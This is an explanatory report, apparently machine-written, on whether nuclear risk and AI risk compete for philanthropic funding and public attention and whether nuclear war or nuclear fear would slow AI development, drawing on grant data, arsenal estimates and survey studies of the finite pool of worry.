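# Nuclear Risk and AI Risk: Do They Compete for Attention and Money, and Would Nuclear Danger Slow AI?

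## What are the two claims, and what must be known to judge them?

Nuclear risk is the chance that a state uses nuclear weapons in war, anywhere from a single detonation to a full exchange between great powers. AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a global catastrophe because people lose control of it, misuse it or fight over it. Foundations, research institutes and government offices work on both risks, and the people in them disagree about how one affects the other, with two claims coming up repeatedly. The competition claim is that the two causes draw on the same limited money, attention and expertise, so more for one means less for the other. The speed claim is that nuclear war, or the prospect of it, would slow the development of advanced AI.

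A person can accept either claim and reject the other, but the two interact. If a nuclear war would delay AI by many years, someone who worried about AI above all might see a benefit in such a war, and so a reason to spend less on preventing one. That reasoning depends on several conditions, which are easy to miss when the two claims are treated as one: the delay would have to be long, people would have to use it well, the gain would have to outweigh the war's damage, and money withheld from nuclear work would have to go to AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to reduce AI risk.

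### Competition, in both directions

Some people fear that concern about nuclear war draws resources away from AI safety. Others fear that concern about AI draws resources away from nuclear risk. Gross (2026) argues in *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises* that as governments and philanthropists moved money towards pandemics, AI and climate change, careers in nuclear policy narrowed and the supply of young specialists began to shrink. Gross also blames the wars in Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine and the tension over Taiwan for taking up policymakers' time, and decades without a nuclear war for breeding complacency. Gross does not separate AI's share of the decline from that of the other causes, and we need to know that share to judge the competition claim.

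Economists call this effect crowding out, meaning that a gain in money or attention for one cause makes another lose some that it would otherwise have had. If a family has one free evening a week and a fixed sum to spend on it, a daughter who takes up the violin has to give up her swimming lessons, so the violin crowds out the swimming. But if the pool had closed for repairs that month, the lessons would have stopped anyway, and the violin would not have crowded them out. Two causes can also be complements, which means that progress or concern on one makes work on the other easier or more valuable. If the daughter's brother learns the piano, for example, the violin becomes more worth practising because the two can play together.

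The closed pool represents the counterfactual, or what would have happened otherwise, which is the hardest thing to establish about any grant. Funding records show where money went but seldom where it would have gone if the funder had not chosen AI. A good test of crowding out therefore has to rely on substitutes for that information.

One of these is overlap among donors. A dollar moves from nuclear work to AI safety only if its donor would otherwise have given it to nuclear work, so donors who never showed any interest in nuclear weapons take nothing from the nuclear field, however much they give to AI safety. Another is timing. If nuclear grants began to fall before AI money started to rise, the fall must have had some other cause, at least at first. Timing can rule out AI as the cause more easily than it can confirm it, since two budgets may move in opposite directions for unrelated reasons.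 The most direct evidence would be a funder's own account of the choice, or a comparison with similar funders who took no interest in AI, to see whether their nuclear grants held up or fell just as far.

Money, attention and expertise need separate tests. A donor cannot spend the same dollar twice, but a person can start to worry about a second danger without worrying less about the first. An expert's time is limited, but skills carry over between fields. Gross recalls that when the Cold War ended and nuclear issues lost their central place, arms control scholars recast their work as nonproliferation, the effort to stop new states and armed groups from getting the bomb, and kept their funding through the 1990s and 2000s. A count of people with "arms control" in their job titles would have shown a decline, even though much of the work continued under a new name.

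Something similar could be happening between nuclear policy and AI. Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, which makes grants to reduce nuclear danger, pays researchers to study the effects of technologies including AI-enabled targeting, with a particular focus on where AI and nuclear weapons meet. Gross names AI safety researchers as natural partners for nuclear specialists, because automated early-warning systems could shorten the time leaders have to decide in a crisis. Any tally that assigns each grant to a single field will wrongly count this kind of work as a loss to the other.

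Proving that crowding out happens would not show that it does harm. That depends on marginal value, which is the good done by the next dollar or hour spent on a cause, not the average one. A donor who switches from nuclear work to AI safety improves matters only if the next dollar does more good in AI safety.

### Three versions of the speed claim

The speed claim covers three quite different ideas, and evidence for one does little for the others.

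**War slows AI.** In this version, war destroys what AI development depends on. Developers train and run AI systems on compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Making the chips requires factories and suppliers in many countries, and running them in data centres takes a great deal of electricity. A war could disrupt any of these. It could also bring nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities cools the planet and crops fail, leaving survivors with more urgent work than machine learning. To judge this version, one has to know which war is meant, since a single detonation and a full exchange would affect the chip supply very differently. One also has to know which facilities would survive and how long survivors would need to replace the rest.

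The length of the delay matters as much as whether there is one. People who make the speed claim usually mean a delay to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, considers even six weeks substantial, because only a few months usually separate the American developers from one another, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. On those figures, a war that set one country back by a year might change who leads without postponing AGI much. The lost time could also be partly made up later. If researchers kept improving their methods while the hardware was out of action, progress could jump once it was restored. The restored hardware would then be a hardware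 overhang, a stock of unused or newly restored compute that lets AI advance suddenly when an obstacle disappears.

**Fear slows AI.** Nuclear danger might slow AI even if no weapon is used. Nuclear deterrence depends on the second strike, a nuclear power's ability to retaliate after an enemy has hit it first. A government that believed a rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or disable its missiles might threaten the rival until the work stopped. Investors might also refuse to build data centres in places that looked like targets. Evidence for this claim would be a project that a company or state delayed, with some sign that nuclear danger was the reason. Evidence of general anxiety would not be enough, because fear of falling behind a nuclear-armed rival could just as easily lead a government to spend more on AI.

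**Crises make limits easier to agree on.** In this version, a nuclear scare leads rival leaders to negotiate, they set up communication channels and rules, and the habit of negotiating spreads to AI. The evidence would have to come from the diplomatic record, ideally an AI agreement that followed a nuclear crisis and whose negotiators said the crisis influenced them. Any slowdown would come from the limits themselves, so one would also have to check that they were strict enough to change what developers do.

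### Nuclear weapons after New START

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimates that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use. The rest were retired, and most of those were Russian or American warheads due to be dismantled. About 4,012 warheads were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

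Russia has about 4,400 usable warheads, the United States 3,700, China 620, France about 290 and the United Kingdom about 225, according to SIPRI figures cited by the Russian newspaper Kommersant in *Три в уме*. The other four nuclear states have roughly 500 together, so Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of all usable warheads.

The world's total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but according to Kristensen and Korda, this is only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. Their estimate of the usable stockpile rose by about 130 in a year, partly because they reassessed Russia's forces. China added around 20 warheads over the same period. It now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, although it stores most of its warheads separately from the missiles.

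Until February 2026, the New START treaty limited the two largest nuclear arsenals. Signed by the American and Russian presidents in 2010, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). Strategic weapons are long-range; the treaty did not cover shorter-range tactical weapons, of which Russia has more. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep observing the central limits informally for a year. President Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports how each government responded. Russia said it would respect the old limits for as long as the United States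 did. The United States wanted a new treaty that covered all Russian nuclear weapons and also dealt with China's build-up. China declined to join disarmament talks at this stage and told the two larger powers to cut first. The treaty's expiry removed the legal barrier to a surge in deployments, though it did not in itself set one off. It also ended the official declarations that outsiders had used to check the numbers.

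No successor is in sight. Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this useful but far too little, and notes that the same three countries, with France and Britain, have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Trump also told NBC that he and Xi had discussed AI and agreed that guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The fact that both subjects came up on one trip is weak evidence that nuclear diplomacy helps bring about limits on AI, because nothing in the account suggests that one conversation led to the other, and the nuclear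 conversation produced neither a timetable nor a negotiation.

### AI at the end of 2026

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems. In early December 2026 the commentator thezvi, in *AI #197*, named OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest of these frontier models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data that autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI itself, ABC News reports in its Anthropic story. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does far worse on messy, real research work than benchmarks and well-known forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. The two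 findings can both be true, since a system may improve quickly on tasks with a clear right answer and still struggle with poorly defined ones.

People who want to slow AI worry that its abilities are growing faster than anyone's means of controlling them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among the dangers, and asks the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on prevention can keep up. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, have proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. All three lead companies that sell AI and would lose revenue in a slowdown, but could benefit from common rules that also bind their competitors. Amodei's company, Anthropic, has nonetheless put off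 training its next model until at least January. Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

His argument also adds a condition to the speed claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. He argues that the odds depend on how carefully developers train and test their systems, and on how societies govern them. If he is right, extra time reduces AI risk only when somebody can use it. It therefore matters a great deal whether the time comes from an orderly slowdown or from a war that scatters researchers and brings down governments.

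### Existential and catastrophic outcomes

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A disaster that kills enormous numbers of people is not existential if the survivors eventually rebuild. Writers on the subject sometimes call such a disaster "merely" catastrophic, which sounds callous but marks a real difference, since there would still be people who could put things right.

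A large nuclear war would be a catastrophe by any account, and the weapons for it already exist, many of them ready to launch. Whether it could also be existential depends on how severe a nuclear winter would be and whether the survivors could restore farming, industry and government. Current AI systems can already help people do serious harm, but the existential case rests mainly on future systems that would be more capable than people and that people could not switch off or correct. If such systems came about and escaped control, recovery might be impossible. METR's and Naam's readings of the evidence do not settle whether such systems will come about, or how soon.

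Two funders can therefore accept the same contested estimates of how likely each disaster is and still rank the causes differently, if one counts only existential outcomes and the other counts deaths over the next few decades. The distinction matters even more for the idea that a nuclear war might be worth having because it would delay AI. The war would certainly be a catastrophe, the delay might not reduce existential risk, and the war would carry some existential risk of its own.

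## Do nuclear risk and AI risk compete for the same donors' money?

Philanthropists give far more to AI safety than to nuclear work. In the early 2020s foundations spent roughly $30 million to $50 million a year on nuclear danger. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving, published about $409 million in grants for AI and other catastrophic risks. The donors who left the nuclear field were mostly not the people who built up AI safety, so this gap is weak evidence that AI took the nuclear field's money. Competition is more plausible among a small group of newer donors who worry about global catastrophes in general and could have given to either cause.

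### The nuclear record

Most figures for nuclear philanthropy come from records kept by the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of foundations, and Candid, a nonprofit that collects grant data and was called Foundation Center until 2019. They gather data on grants from the largest American foundations and from others that volunteer it, sort the grants by issue, and publish the results in an index and an online Funding Map. The first edition of their *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2016) lists 125 grants for nuclear issues in 2013, totaling $29.8 million. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, gives the Map's totals for 2016 to 2021. They rise from $45.9 million in 2016 to $83.7 million in 2018, then drop to $27.2 million in 2021.

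Late reporting probably explains part of the two-thirds fall over three years. Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2019) puts nuclear grants for 2017 at $48.1 million, while the Map's figure for the same year, as quoted by Manifold, is $72.9 million. The figures most likely differ because foundations reported more grants after the Index came out. The compilers may also have moved grants between categories, or changed how they treat grants from one foundation to another, which the 2016 edition left out to avoid double counting.

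Manifold quoted the 2021 total in about 2022, when foundations had had little time to report. If that total was as incomplete as the early one for 2017, the real figure for 2021 would be about $41 million, and nuclear giving would still have halved since 2018. The peak may partly reflect a few large grants that covered several years. The method also inflates the totals somewhat, because the compilers count the full value of a grant under every issue it touches. For example, a grant on nuclear power and climate security would count in full under both headings.

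These records also show why people quote such different totals for the field. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) used the Funders Group's data to estimate private giving at about $47 million a year. About $15 million of that came from the MacArthur Foundation, which was about to leave the field. Toma expected the total to settle at $42 million because the philanthropic adviser Longview planned to add about $10 million a year. Most of Longview's money did not arrive, and without it the total would be $32 million. So estimates near $50 million describe the field before MacArthur left and those near $30 million after.

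These figures count only money from foundations. GiveWell's *Nuclear weapons policy* (2015) notes that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the largest nonprofits in the field, had a budget of $17 million to $18 million a year, most of it from other sources. Governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency spend much more on managing nuclear risks.

### The AI safety record

Spending on AI safety started from a lower base. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that it totaled about $9 million in 2017. By 2019, donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, were giving about $40 million. The philosopher Toby Ord put the figure for 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. In 2023, the two largest funders were Open Philanthropy, which gave about $46 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which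 gave about $30 million.

The big jump came after that. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, last updated on 1 November 2026, Coefficient's public records for 2025 list $324.3 million from its fund for advanced AI and $85.0 million from a broader fund for global catastrophic risks. The $409 million is the sum of the two, so not all of it is AI money. The records also omit some AI grants, since Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, which is more than the records list for the whole AI fund.

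| Year | Foundation grants for nuclear issues | Giving to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $29.8M | – |
| 2016 | $45.9M | – |
| 2017 | $72.9M (early count: $48.1M) | about $9M |
| 2018 | $83.7M | – |
| 2019 | $49.8M | about $40M from effective altruist donors |
| 2020 | $33.5M | $10M to $50M |
| 2021 | $27.2M, probably incomplete | – |
| 2023 | about $30M (estimate) | about $76M from the two largest funders |
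| 2025 | – | about $566M, with overlaps and some non-AI grants |
| 2026 | – | about $1.85B expected, with the same problems |

The last two AI figures are total funding from the 13 funders in Manifund's table, and they overstate funding for AI safety. More than half of the 2026 figure is the $1 billion that Coefficient plans to spend on catastrophic risks, which include engineered pandemics as well as AI. Another $250 million is Manifund's estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. By November, the foundation had still not published a list of the grants covered by that estimate.

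The table also counts some money twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August, passed most of its remaining money to applicants through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme for pooling donors' grants, and the table has a row for each. Manifund's compiler thinks the overlap makes little difference to the overall picture, and that seems right for the size of the field. It matters more for working out who chooses between causes, because the same few people supply the money for several of the funders listed. Moskovitz, for instance, also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and pledged money to Lightcone Commons.

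Manifund's database of individual grants doesn't avoid these problems. *Announcing Trace*, the post that introduced it in August 2026, gave a total of $2.8 billion in AI safety funding, and by November the figure was $3.5 billion. Some of that increase will be old grants that the compilers found after August, and the total includes rough estimates for money that funders never disclosed.

Judging by the dates, AI safety could still account for some of the decline in nuclear funding. AI safety gained perhaps $30 million a year between 2017 and 2019, and nuclear grants began to fall in the middle of that period. AI's far larger gains after 2023 came too late to explain the drop in nuclear grants between 2018 and 2021 or MacArthur's decision to leave, which it had announced by mid-2021. Whether the smaller, earlier rise drew on nuclear money depends on who the donors were.

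### Why MacArthur left

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation had worked on international security since 1984. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, Krepon credits MacArthur and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, another large foundation, with supporting the people at Harvard, Stanford and Brookings who worked out how to secure Soviet weapons as the Soviet Union broke up. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* gives the fullest account of MacArthur's departure.

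In 2015 MacArthur narrowed its programmes to a few priorities, including four time-limited "big bets": nuclear challenges, climate change, criminal justice and Nigeria. The nuclear bet aimed to end the production and stockpiling of fissile material, the highly enriched uranium and plutonium that nuclear weapons need. MacArthur spent about $20 million a year on it, somewhat more than Toma's average of $15 million for 2014 to 2020.

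Inside Philanthropy reports that MacArthur dropped nuclear work from its big bets in late 2020 and announced a closing programme in early 2021, while Toma dates the announcement to June 2021. MacArthur promised a last $30 million over three years and no new money after 2023. Twenty-eight organisations soon received $21.3 million of this. The largest share, $9.2 million, went to continuing dialogues on nuclear dangers, and the rest went to recruiting people from a wider range of backgrounds, research that questioned deterrence, and work on the links between nuclear and climate risks. Some grantees still faced an immediate shortfall. Tierney, who led the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, reported losing $335,000 a year, the Center's largest grant.

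MacArthur's own explanation was that the programme would not reach its goal. Valerie Chang, who ran it, told Inside Philanthropy that evidence from grantees and experts offered no "line of sight" to the result the foundation wanted. An outside evaluation in February 2021 reached a similar conclusion about the fissile-material strategy. Events had set the strategy back, above all President Trump's 2018 decision to leave the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme.

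But the evaluators had assessed only that strategy, and they warned readers against applying their findings to the whole nuclear field. The findings were a reason for MacArthur to stop its work on fissile material, but not to leave nuclear weapons altogether, since it could have picked a different nuclear goal. And if Inside Philanthropy has the dates right, MacArthur had made its decision before the evaluation appeared, though its managers may have seen the findings early.

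People in the field explain MacArthur's exit in different ways. Some outsiders inferred that the foundation had spent a great deal and achieved too little. Others think the exit had more to do with internal politics and changing priorities, and that the evaluation just happened at the same time. The foundation's public statements don't settle the matter. Chang said that grantees had made a deep difference to the field, which seems inconsistent with closing the programme for lack of results, although she may have been distinguishing between the field and the fissile-material goal.

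None of these explanations involves AI. If MacArthur's nuclear money went to another cause, the obvious candidates were its other big bets (climate, criminal justice and Nigeria), but Chang said those would end too. MacArthur may have had undisclosed reasons, but if it had preferred AI safety, it would probably have become a large AI safety funder afterwards, and it is not among the funders Manifund lists.

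MacArthur also followed other foundations that had left the field long before AI safety had much money. Toma's examples include the W. Alton Jones Foundation, which dissolved, and the Hewlett Foundation, which ended its nuclear security programme. *War and Peace Hall of Fame*, a survey of donors in the field, describes funders turning from peace and security to other subjects after the Cold War, even as American foundations greatly increased their giving abroad. The Nation describes the same shift using the example of the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank that in the early 1980s got more than half its funding for work on foreign and military policy. By 2015 foundations were devoting less than 1 per cent of their giving to international security.

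Toma estimated that MacArthur's departure would leave a gap of only about $5 million a year, based on the $15 million MacArthur had given on average minus the $10 million Longview expected to bring in. Toma listed Longview's future giving among the main uncertainties and warned that totals could mislead, because a number of the groups MacArthur had supported had few other large donors. In 2023 Longview's nuclear programme had only about $500,000 to allocate, so by Toma's method the gap was close to $15 million.

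### Donors who could have funded either cause

The money Longview was waiting for was to come from the Future Fund, which was backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and opened in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. The fund meant to support both causes. It planned to put about $10 million a year into nuclear work, and Longview hired two specialists to find good grants. By August 2022 the fund had also committed about $32 million to AI safety. FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund closed, which ended the nuclear plan and may have left some of the AI grants unpaid.

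Open Philanthropy is a more likely case of AI funding crowding out nuclear funding. It reviewed nuclear weapons policy in 2015, on GiveWell's site, and identified work outside the United States and American advocacy as the largest gaps. After FTX collapsed, it was one of the few donors that could easily have replaced the funding from both the Future Fund and MacArthur. Instead it raised its standard for new grants, concentrated on AI safety and biosecurity, and did not fill the nuclear funding gap.

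That was a choice among causes by a donor that had seriously considered nuclear work. Still, nuclear groups lost money they had hoped for, not money they already had. Toma names MacArthur and Carnegie as the field's largest supporters, and Open Philanthropy's decision did not take money from either. We also don't know where the money would have gone if AI had not been an option. Open Philanthropy might have funded nuclear work, spent more on biosecurity or global health, or kept the money for later.

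In *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, Jacco (2025) compiled grants from funders connected with effective altruism. A quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's giving to long-term causes showed more money for AI than in the previous five years or so and about the same for other long-term causes. If so, the growth in AI grants came from new money or from causes outside this group, such as global health.

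A commenter objected that this did not fit what was happening to organisations that study other catastrophes. ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after disasters such as a nuclear winter, had been forced to shrink drastically, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had shrunk too. Jacco replied that the breakdown covered only Open Philanthropy, so cuts by other funders would not appear in it. The "everything else" category also includes biosecurity, so nuclear grants could have fallen while the total held steady. The 2025 data are even less reliable, because Open Philanthropy's public database may have been missing up to half of that year's grants on catastrophic risks.

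The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another of those funders, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. In 2025 it recommended roughly $34 million, of which about $29.4 million, or 86 per cent, went to AI. The true share could be anywhere from 82 to 89 per cent, because the estimate sorts organisations by the work described on their websites, and some work in two fields. Biosecurity received about $2.6 million. Catastrophic risks other than AI and pandemics, a category that includes nuclear war, received around $161,000.

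The Fund apparently used to support a wider range of work, including efforts to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The shift toward AI looks like crowding out, but there is no equally careful breakdown of the early rounds, so we can't tell how much money nuclear work lost, if any. Its share could have fallen while its dollar amount held steady, if the Fund's total grew. The shift seems to have happened by 2023, when AI accounted for about $30 million of the Fund's $33 million.

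The Fund's total rose to $64 million in 2026, and it added separate rounds of $2 million to $4 million each for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, but none for nuclear war. AI had not used up the Fund's money, since it could afford three new subjects. Its organisers did not make nuclear war a priority.

Longview, which advises wealthy donors, runs both an AI fund and a nuclear fund. Manifund reports that Longview directed over $75 million to all causes in 2025, including over $60 million to AI safety, which leaves something like $15 million for everything else. Longview mostly recommends grants, and the donors make the final decision. It kept its nuclear programme going through the years when the programme had almost nothing to spend, so the shortage came from donors who preferred other causes or had never thought about nuclear risk.

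### How much money came back in 2026

Some nuclear funding has since returned. In April 2025 Carnegie launched a joint fund, the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, with Longview, PAX sapiens and Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reports that the $10.2 million was to last two years and that the members hoped to raise more.

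Carnegie Corporation of New York published two grant announcements on 29 January 2026. *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) lists grants to 20 organisations. *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) describes $5.44 million for 12 projects, which the consortium's members picked from nearly 500 applications.

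Adding the two gives $13.6 million, but that counts some money twice, because eight of Carnegie's 20 grants, totaling $2.985 million, went to projects that the Consortium had chosen. For example, the think tank New America appears with $400,000 in Carnegie's list and $650,000 in the Consortium's, because the larger figure includes Carnegie's grant and money from other funders. Without the double counting, the new money announced that day was about $10.7 million, with $8.2 million from Carnegie and about $2.5 million from all the other funders together. The Consortium's awards presumably also come out of the $10.2 million announced in 2025, so adding them to that figure would double count them too.

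This was a large commitment for Carnegie, equal to about two years of its average nuclear giving. It has given about $180 million to nuclear work since 1983, or a little over $4 million a year, not adjusted for inflation. But the field's funding recovered only partially at best, since the whole $10.7 million is less than MacArthur alone used to give in a typical year. Carnegie, which calls itself the largest remaining philanthropic funder of nuclear security, had also been a major supporter all along, so the new donors brought much less than the headline figures suggest.

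The Consortium's first-round awards also covered only about 8 per cent of the value of the promising proposals, which Longview puts at more than $68 million. The members held a second call in May 2026. The $68 million is not a reliable measure of what the field could spend well, because applicants ask for as much as they think they can get and a promising proposal may not be worth funding. But it suggests that the field is short of money rather than projects.

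Concern about AI has even brought some money into nuclear work. One Carnegie grant gives the Institute for Security and Technology $400,000 for a programme that trains people in both nuclear policy and AI, and another pays for AI simulations of how a nuclear crisis might escalate. Donors whose main interest is AI can therefore fund AI-related work at nuclear organisations, though the amounts are still small.

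### Which cause could take money from the other?

Nuclear philanthropy is too small to draw much money away from AI safety. It totals $30 million to $50 million a year, which is 7 to 12 per cent of the $409 million that Coefficient listed for 2025, or 9 to 15 per cent if one counts only its dedicated AI fund. If every nuclear donor had switched to AI safety in 2025, AI safety would have gained less than Coefficient alone adds to its AI giving in an ordinary year. None of the donors described here cut AI grants to pay for nuclear ones.

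Moving money from AI to nuclear risk would make a much bigger difference than the reverse. A tenth of Coefficient's $409 million, about $41 million, would roughly double nuclear philanthropy, and about a sixth would have paid for every promising proposal in the Consortium's first round. AI funders are so much larger that even a slight change in their interests can transform the nuclear field, while a complete change in nuclear funders' interests would have little effect on AI safety groups.

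This means AI could crowd out nuclear work, but it doesn't show that it has. The largest known loss was MacArthur's funding, and there is no sign that AI played any part in it. The Future Fund's $10 million was lost because FTX failed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did shift from a wider range of causes towards AI, but the amount nuclear work lost as a result is unknown and probably small compared with the loss of MacArthur's funding. The remaining case is Open Philanthropy, which had enough money to replace what was lost but gave priority to AI and biosecurity.

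If Open Philanthropy would otherwise have replaced MacArthur's funding, its choice of other causes cost nuclear work about $15 million a year, roughly half of what the field had left. But nobody has shown that it would have done so, and if it would have, the loss would be due to its spending on biosecurity as well as AI. The best-supported conclusion is that AI did not cause the fall in nuclear funding but may have slowed the recovery by attracting the donors most likely to step in.

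## Does public attention to one threat reduce attention to the other?

When a large new threat appears, people read and talk less about older ones, but most surveys find that they worry about the older ones as much as before. The best evidence comes from studies of how the COVID-19 pandemic affected concern about climate change. Nobody seems to have run the same kind of test on nuclear war and AI, so any claim about whether one distracts the public from the other relies on analogy.

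### Three hypotheses about fear

The finite pool of worry hypothesis holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so they grow less afraid of other threats when they grow more afraid of one. The psychologist Elke Weber developed it to explain why concern about the environment comes and goes. The finite pool of attention hypothesis makes the weaker claim that time spent thinking and talking about one threat leaves less time for others, though people still fear the others just as much. Affect generalisation is the opposite of the pool of worry, because fear of one danger makes a person more anxious in general, including about other dangers. After a nuclear scare, people would fear AI less under the first hypothesis, think about it less but fear it just as much under the second, and fear it more under the third.

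| Hypothesis | Time people give to AI risk | Worry about AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Finite pool of worry | Probably falls | Falls |
| Finite pool of attention | Falls | Stays the same |
| Affect generalisation | No clear prediction | Rises |

Fear of one threat can spread to another, even when people are paying less attention to the second. For example, someone who follows a missile crisis for a week may read nothing about AI and still end the week more afraid of AI.

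Before 2020 there was little evidence for the finite pool of worry. *Lost in between crises* (Ekinci and Van Lange, 2023) found only one direct test, with 14 farmers. Those who saw a forecast of a very dry spring worried more about the climate and less about other risks, such as political uncertainty. The paper also cites polls in which the share of Americans who called climate change very serious fell from 47 per cent in 2006 to 35 per cent in 2009, as the financial crisis took hold. But politicians were also changing what they said about the climate in those years, and voters may have followed them.

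### Climate concern during the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic was a good natural experiment because it arrived suddenly and was unrelated to people's views on climate change. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) followed people in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about COVID-19 and attention to it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not.

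An early poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), describes the data. The researchers gathered about 15,000 survey responses in six cities between December 2019 and August 2020, 5,000 more from a representative American sample, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. To analyse the city surveys, they fitted a model of this form:

answer = constant + b × log(daily COVID-19 cases) + controls

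The analysis controlled for income, age, sex, education, political ideology, city and date. The supplement to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* reports a b of +0.01 for worry about climate change and −0.01 for how much people thought about it. For terrorism, which has little to do with a virus, b was about zero for worry and −0.02 for how much people thought about it. A tenfold rise in daily cases went with a change of only a few hundredths of a point in people's answers.

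Worry about terrorism seems to have held steady during the COVID-19 pandemic. The near-zero figure in the supplement does not support the poster's claim that it rose along with COVID-19. On Twitter and in the news, attention to the economy and unemployment rose with attention to COVID-19, presumably because the pandemic was also an economic crisis. News about one threat can therefore draw attention to another when people see a connection between them.

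In the American sample, each extra point of worry about COVID-19 went with about half a point more worry about climate change. This is consistent with affect generalisation, in which fear of one threat spreads to others, but a single survey can't distinguish that from some people worrying about everything. The poster partly addresses this problem, because people whose own worry about COVID-19 had risen also worried more about the climate. However, the link was much weaker for the economy (0.17 points) and absent for illegal immigration, so fear doesn't seem to simply spread to whatever else is on people's minds.

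Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change just as serious as before. On the fourth, their average rating of its seriousness for "you and your family" fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. They had become slightly more likely to accept that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose COVID-19.

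About a third of the original panel did not answer the second survey, and those who dropped out may have been the ones losing interest. The 14 months also included climate protests and the Australian wildfires, which could have offset a drop in concern caused by the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues think this is unlikely because the pandemic affected their respondents much more directly.

Climate discussion on social media changed far more than survey answers did. In the same article, Evensen and colleagues report that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before March 2020 to 0.064 per cent in the months after. Climate protests had raised the earlier figure, but even the lowest monthly share before the pandemic was above the highest after it began. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and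 colleagues (2022) found that Americans shared 80 per cent less climate content on Facebook as the virus spread in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires.

Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, go further and argue that worry itself fell. They found that when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, people tweeted less about climate change, and their tweets about it expressed less fear and anger. The yearly number of climate tweets fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, even though Twitter had more users in 2021, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), applies three standard lists of emotional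 words to nearly 24 million tweets and finds the same pattern. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

### Why surveys and tweets disagree

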